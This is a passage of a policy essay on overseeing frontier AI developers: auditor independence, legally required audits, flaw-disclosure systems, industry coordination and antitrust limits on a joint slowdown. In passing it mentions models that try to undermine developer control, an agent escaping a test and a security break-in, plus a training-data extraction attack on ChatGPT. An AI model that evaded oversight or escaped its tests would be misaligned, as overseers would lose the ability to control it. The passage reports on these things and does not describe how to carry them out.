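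Developers could also shop around for a lenient auditor. Suppose five auditors each have an independent 80% chance of noticing a serious fault. If the developer has to use one of them, it gets a clean report 20% of the time. If it can quietly hire all five and publish only the best report, its chance rises to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). Requiring developers to disclose every audit they commission would remove most of this advantage.

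The best evidence for changing who pays auditors comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The researchers assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. An AI auditor's judgement is also harder to recheck than a smoke reading. Still, frontier developers could easily pay into such a fund.

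METR relies on donations instead of fees, and donors committed around $71 million over six months in 2026. It therefore has no paying client to please, but it still depends on developers to grant it access.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also need the company's staff to talk to them. Wijk and colleagues spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers during their investigation. OpenAI's technical contact for METR was Tomek Korbak. OpenAI dismissed him that autumn, along with two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

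According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said on October 9 that the three researchers had committed a "breach of trust" and violated clear policies on sensitive information. It denied firing them over safety or for speaking out. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

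Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak tried to follow the rules as they stood. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, asked the company to remove that access, and reported opening a sensitive message by accident. All three deny leaking to the press.

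Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because OpenAI has not said what information it means. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and the three have an interest in defending themselves. But the dispute could harm future audits even if OpenAI was right. An engineer who doesn't know which conversations with an auditor could get them fired will probably say less. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside organisations, which is reasonable whoever is right about the dismissals.

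On September 12, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators and give them the same access as an employee, as Anthropic had already pledged to do. On November 16, the day California sued OpenAI, the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research said six of its staff would spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception.

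NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilots appear much more restrictive than Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that their access falls short. However, the pilots are longer than the July investigation, and Apollo has won the right to explain publicly the limits it worked under. If Apollo uses that right, readers will at least know which parts of the company it could not examine.

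### Audits required by law

Legislators have considered compulsory audits several times. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Its successor, SB 53, only requires them to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators. An early version of New York's RAISE Act also required annual audits, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill.

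The EU comes closer to requiring outside scrutiny. Developers that sign the safety chapter of its code of practice promise to have independent evaluators test their most capable models. They can skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they look for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The second exception is understandable while there are so few evaluators, but a developer could use it as an excuse to avoid outside testing. The code also focuses on models, so an evaluator could meet its requirements without learning much about how the company makes decisions.

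In Congress, the Obernolte–Trahan draft would require four named companies to be audited twice a year. Such a duty would stop a developer from refusing an audit or ending one early. Legislators would still have to specify how much access auditors get, their right to publish and the level of assurance an audit must provide. Otherwise a company could comply by hiring a lenient firm to spend three weeks querying one model.

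### Protecting independent researchers

Researchers who test released models without an invitation need a different kind of protection. To find out whether a model will help with a crime, they have to ask it to, and the company's automated systems may treat them as criminals. Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that developers promise not to sue researchers who test models in good faith and disclose faults responsibly, and not to close their accounts.

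Brundage and colleagues support such protections for auditors and researchers who follow good practice, as long as careless testers remain liable for harm. Developers who sign the EU's code promise not to retaliate against qualified evaluators. These protections are a small burden on developers and let more people look for faults. But they can't help anyone examine an unreleased model, and a researcher whose account was protected could still have received the secretly weakened answers that Anthropic planned for users of Fable 5.

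### Private regulators with a licence

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any that failed. Private regulators could bring in expertise that governments struggle to hire, and could change their methods without waiting for a legislature.

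Companies would prefer the least demanding regulator, so the system depends on the government noticing when one is lax. That works for common harms but badly for rare disasters. Suppose a strict regulator keeps the chance of a disaster at 2% a year and a lax one lets it rise to 5%. After ten years, the strict regulator has an 82% chance of having had no disaster, and the lax one has a 60% chance. The government could not tell from their records which one was lax, so it would need to inspect their work directly.

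Fathom, an American non-profit, promotes a related idea called independent verification organisations. A government would license these organisations, and developers could volunteer to be certified by them. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill based on this idea, offered certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits, and Dean Ball's framework from the same year proposed a similar bargain. Legal protection would give companies a strong reason to take part. But lawsuits under older laws are currently the main way American states hold AI developers to account. If certification were easy to get, the public would give up some of that accountability for very little in return.

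### What a voluntary audit can check

Audits not required by law have the most effect on a developer's internal safety decisions. They can show whether the company ran the tests it describes, guards its model weights properly and follows its own rules. Customers and insurers can require such an audit as a condition of doing business, and a company that wants their trust may agree to quite deep scrutiny. In principle, an auditor could also check whether a developer secretly gives some customers worse answers. But if the developer openly refuses to serve them, there is no false claim for an auditor to expose.

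Audits have almost no effect on prices. They may reduce the companies' influence over legislation by training independent experts, but only if those experts can publish what they learn. Asawa and Gonzalez complain that current evaluations create no lasting body of public knowledge. OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in METR's public report, which suggests how much can stay private even when a company cooperates.

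A voluntary audit can also substitute for evidence that a company doesn't want to release. In August, Rep. Casar asked OpenAI for its logs of the July incidents. In a follow-up letter, his office complained that OpenAI had not released them and had instead pointed to documents already published, including the report by METR and Redwood Research. MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* describes a coalition that wanted the government to investigate with help from independent auditors, which would have combined METR's expertise with legal power. METR's investigators had agreed not to ask whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern. California's attorney general did ask, using a subpoena, and according to his complaint, OpenAI told his office about more than 80 incidents.

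## Shared risk management between developers

An audit or a subpoena can show what happened inside one company, but its competitors may have the same problem. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, other AI companies came forward with worrying incidents of their own. In shared risk management, developers, researchers and users pool warnings about such incidents and agree on how to respond. This should spread the warnings sooner, without waiting for a statute.

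### How software flaws get fixed

Software companies have used coordinated vulnerability disclosure for about 30 years. As *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) explains, someone who finds a security flaw tells the software's maker first and allows it time to fix the flaw before telling the public. The maker reproduces the flaw and writes a patch to correct it. If many products contain the same faulty code, a coordination centre such as CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University can warn all their makers together. The finder and the maker then publish the details, and users install the patch. Finders usually set a deadline, often 90 days, and publish when it passes even if there is no patch, because a maker with unlimited time might do nothing.

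The process starts only when somebody finds the flaw, which can take years even in open-source code that anyone can inspect. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, an open-source program that encrypts much of the web's traffic. From March 2012, a missing check let attackers read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory at a time, which could include passwords. Nobody reported it until April 2014. OpenSSL had one full-time programmer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Large technology companies started paying for its upkeep only after the flaw became public.

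An attacker took advantage of open development to get into XZ Utils, a compression program found in most versions of Linux. Under the name Jia Tan, they began making helpful contributions in late 2021, and about a year later the overworked maintainer shared control with them. In February 2024 they added a backdoor that could have let them run commands on servers around the world. They hid part of it in test files and part in a script that came with the release but was missing from the public code, where a reviewer would normally look. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor about five weeks after its release, after noticing that logging in to his machine took half a second longer than usual.

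Openness helped Freund trace the delay because he could inspect the software. But in both cases, the number of people who could inspect it mattered much less than whether anyone had the time and a reason to. Open-weight models have the same problem, and their weights are far harder to read than code.

### Reporting flaws in AI models

A program that leaks passwords is clearly broken, but people can disagree about whether a chatbot should have answered a question. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's intended purpose and scope. A developer therefore has to publish that purpose and scope before anyone can show that the model has a flaw. Fixes are also less certain than in ordinary software, since a model retrained to refuse one version of a dangerous request may still answer another.

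Shayne Longpre and co-authors proposed three changes in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Researchers would file standard reports and follow agreed rules for testing. Developers would accept reports of every kind of flaw and protect good-faith researchers from legal action. A coordination centre would pass each report to all the developers it might concern. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that the centre could tag reports, so that Meta could subscribe to all reports about Llama 3.3 and a government agency to all those about cybersecurity.

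Some researchers already follow the software industry's practice of telling a developer about a flaw before publishing it. In July 2023 a group that included Google DeepMind staff found that ChatGPT, when told to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, would eventually print passages from its training data, including people's contact details. The group told OpenAI at the end of August and published its findings 90 days later.

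Researchers with fewer connections may not know whom to tell about a flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports. One form had 53 fields and another had seven, and the systems classified flaws differently. Someone who found a flaw in four companies' models might therefore have to describe it four times. The paper found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when their models could plausibly have the same flaw.

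Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a form for reporting flaws in AI systems, with help from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It has six required fields and can send one report to several developers, security agencies and databases. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes. A developer that receives a report still doesn't have to act on it.

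Incident databases record harm that has already happened. The best known, the AI Incident Database, relies heavily on news reports, so it contains little about what companies don't disclose, which could be a lot. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Many may be trivial, but outsiders can't tell which without access to the records.

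Aviation offers a way to collect such reports. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations if the pilot reports them within ten days. Pilots cooperate partly because of this protection, which AI companies cannot arrange without a regulator.

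The AI industry has announced similar projects. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group linked to Nvidia, presented plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). OpenAI and more than 130 other companies have called for a coordinated response to AI-enabled security threats (Telecompaper, *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security*). Persuading competitors to contribute embarrassing findings to an exchange is much harder than announcing one.

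### The Frontier Model Forum and tests by rivals

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on safety, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports on subjects such as safety frameworks and tests for dangerous abilities. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws in their models or safeguards, threats from people trying to misuse them, and new abilities that could endanger the public. The members share this information privately, which probably makes them more candid but prevents outsiders from checking whether a warning ever led a company to change or delay a model.

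Developers can also test one another's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of whether models invent facts, while its own models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse.

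A competitor has expertise that few auditors can match and a strong motive to find faults, though it also has a motive to exaggerate them. The 2025 exercise covered only models that were already public, as the International Center for Law & Economics points out, so it came too late to influence their release. It also depended on goodwill, and around the same time Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms of service, while saying it would still allow safety testing.

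### Shared tools and the European code

Small developers often can't afford to build their own safeguards. Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), a non-profit launched in February 2025 with backing from OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox, gives away software for detecting harmful material such as child sexual abuse images. OpenAI worked with it on gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that check content against a policy the user writes. Companies lose little by sharing these tools, because few customers choose a service for its abuse filter. But if hundreds of services adopt the same filter, an attacker who finds a way past it can use the same method on all of them. Content filters also can't do much about an agent that escapes from a test.

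The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is a more formal kind of cooperation. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from developers, academics and civil-society groups. According to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), the second draft called for signatories to adopt a safety framework and make it available to the AI Office. Companies had begun adopting these frameworks voluntarily, and the code made them a way to comply with the law.

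The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is cooperative, but much of its force comes from the AI Act. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only its safety chapter, yet the Act still applied to both. By contrast, a company that ignores advice from the Frontier Model Forum may face no consequences.

### Why companies drop safeguards

Suppose two developers each earn $100 million a quarter, and an extra month of safety testing costs each $20 million. If only one skips the testing, it releases its model sooner and takes $30 million of business from the other. Each company that skips testing also adds $30 million to both companies' expected losses from accidents, since customers may lose trust in the whole industry.

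| | B keeps testing | B skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps testing** | A $80m, B $80m | A $20m, B $100m |
| **A skips testing** | A $100m, B $20m | A $40m, B $40m |

A earns $20 million more by skipping the tests whether or not B tests, and the same is true for B. If both skip them, each earns $40 million, half of what each would earn if both tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the idea to frontier developers, each of which would lose too much by slowing down alone.

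Companies that compete every quarter have a way out. Suppose each keeps testing until the other stops, then stops for good. Skipping the tests now gains A $20 million once but costs it $40 million in every later quarter. If A values each quarter's money at a fraction d of the previous quarter's, it will keep testing as long as

20 ≤ 40(d + d² + d³ + …)

which is true whenever d is at least one-third. Most companies value next quarter's income far more than that, so voluntary cooperation could last. But B can respond only if it finds out that A has stopped, and much of this testing happens where competitors can't see it. The threat also fails if A believes that its next model will put it permanently ahead.

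A fine of more than $20 million would also make testing the better choice for A, if A were certain to pay it. But the table leaves out losses to the public. Two companies could keep an agreement and still choose a safeguard that is too weak to protect the public.

### Whether companies kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on the promises they had made to the Biden administration. The companies averaged only a little over half the available points, and 11 of the 16 scored zero on protecting their model weights. The scores are based on what companies disclosed, so some may have had good security that they didn't describe. Even so, the public can rely much less on a promise that outsiders can't check.

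At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to assess severe risks, decide which ones they would consider intolerable, and publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or release a model at all in the most extreme cases. Four more companies joined later. Nine months after the deadline, eight of the 20 signatories had not kept their commitment, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), and none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. The companies that matter most, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all published one. But publishing a framework is easier than keeping the promise not to develop or release a model.

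Anthropic had made the clearest promise to stop. Its 2023 safety policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it removed that unilateral commitment. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that such a promise made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Many people considered Anthropic the most cautious of the leading companies, but it still acted as the payoff table predicts.

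Felstead (2026) reports in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that by June, Anthropic was saying it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The company wanted several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each to be able to confirm that the others had stopped.

Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that in November Anthropic had unilaterally delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January. Dario Amodei said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026,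 *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic loses much less than six weeks because its other research continues during that time.

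Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research into more capable ones. The group estimates that if the leading developer kept this up throughout a period of rapid progress, AI that can fully automate AI research would arrive about two weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay it by about two months. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, and Lifland favours a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. The estimates also measure only delay, whereas Anthropic's main aim was better security and alignment, which could be valuable even if the wait doesn't delay dangerous capabilities.

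The delay shows that a company will sometimes make a real sacrifice when no law or agreement requires it. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay, and nothing obliges its competitors to match it.

### What insiders asked for

The frontier lab employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 asked the US government to help develop the means to slow AI development, which suggests they doubted their employers could arrange this alone. They were not calling for an immediate slowdown, and OpenAI supported the statement. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that companies and governments must prepare to coordinate before they need to, because they will have only worse options if they wait.

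An unofficial copy of the list, made by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Almost a quarter were therefore unwilling to put their names to a fairly mild statement, though they may have had many reasons. Because the signatories chose to take part, their number can't show what most employees think, but it does show that doubts about voluntary coordination are common among people who would have to carry it out, including senior executives.

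### When cooperation becomes a cartel

An agreement that looks like caution can also limit competition. Car makers may lawfully discuss engineering, but in 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for using technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust to agree not to clean it better than the law required. AI developers could likewise use safety meetings to settle on the weakest precautions they could defend, or to delay products that would force them all to cut prices.

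Under American antitrust law, developers take much less legal risk by sharing a report about a flaw than by agreeing when to release a model. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm to competition. But they usually condemn an agreement to limit output without considering the reasons, and a joint pause in releasing models could count as one. Safety may not be a defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. The Institute for Law & AI's *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* explains that professional standards have a better chance of being upheld if they come from a professional body, correct a market failure and don't directly affect prices or output.

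Felstead discusses a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer would pause work on a model that failed a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers would pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk but also little assurance that any of them will. A formal agreement would provide more assurance, but the commitments, inspections and penalties that make it credible would also help prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's product.

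Developers already face an antitrust lawsuit over a proposal to coordinate on safety. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together and asking the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies, alleging an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs may struggle to show that a public exchange of views was a binding agreement, but any company lawyer would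 notice that a request for a waiver was used as evidence against the company that made it.

Officials were suspicious of the request too. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*), and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

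The companies' legal worries seem partly genuine. Just Security reports that developers' employees often blame their own lawyers' caution for the lack of cooperation, and that in late 2024 US agencies withdrew their general guidance on collaboration between competitors. But the law has not stopped all cooperation. OpenAI said in September that it saw no need to wait for an exemption and had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

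New antitrust guidance would probably be enough to let developers share information about flaws, incidents and test methods. Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption, while many wanted agencies to explain what companies may do. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A joint pause, the most ambitious form of cooperation, needs more than guidance. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be to replace voluntary agreement with a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, since obeying a statute is not a conspiracy.

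### Who is left out

A group of large companies can do harm without breaking competition law. If its members agree that every careful developer should run a $50 million testing programme, customers may come to expect one, and smaller competitors won't be able to pay for it. Legislators may also copy the group's practices, as California did when it wrote the leading companies' existing promises into SB 53.

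Developers of open-weight models can share flaw reports and filters as other developers do, but they can't promise that users will keep the safeguards. They also have little reason to join a slowdown led by closed developers. Open models are about four months behind closed ones, so they could catch up if only the closed companies paused for four months, at least if open models can improve without distilling newer closed models.

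Three Chinese companies signed the commitments in Seoul, and 17 Chinese developers made a parallel set of promises in 2024, including one to manage risks throughout a model's development. But the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum and the two that joined in 2024 are all American, and Amodei's proposals deal mainly with a slowdown inside the United States. Lifland objects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and would probably require an international agreement.

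The people AI harms have the least say. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts, of whom nine worked for developers and 14 were academics. Only a few came from groups that represent the public, such as the child-safety organisation Thorn. Most of the experts' organisations were North American or European. A patient who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot can report it to a public database, but cannot attend the meeting where developers decide how much testing is enough.
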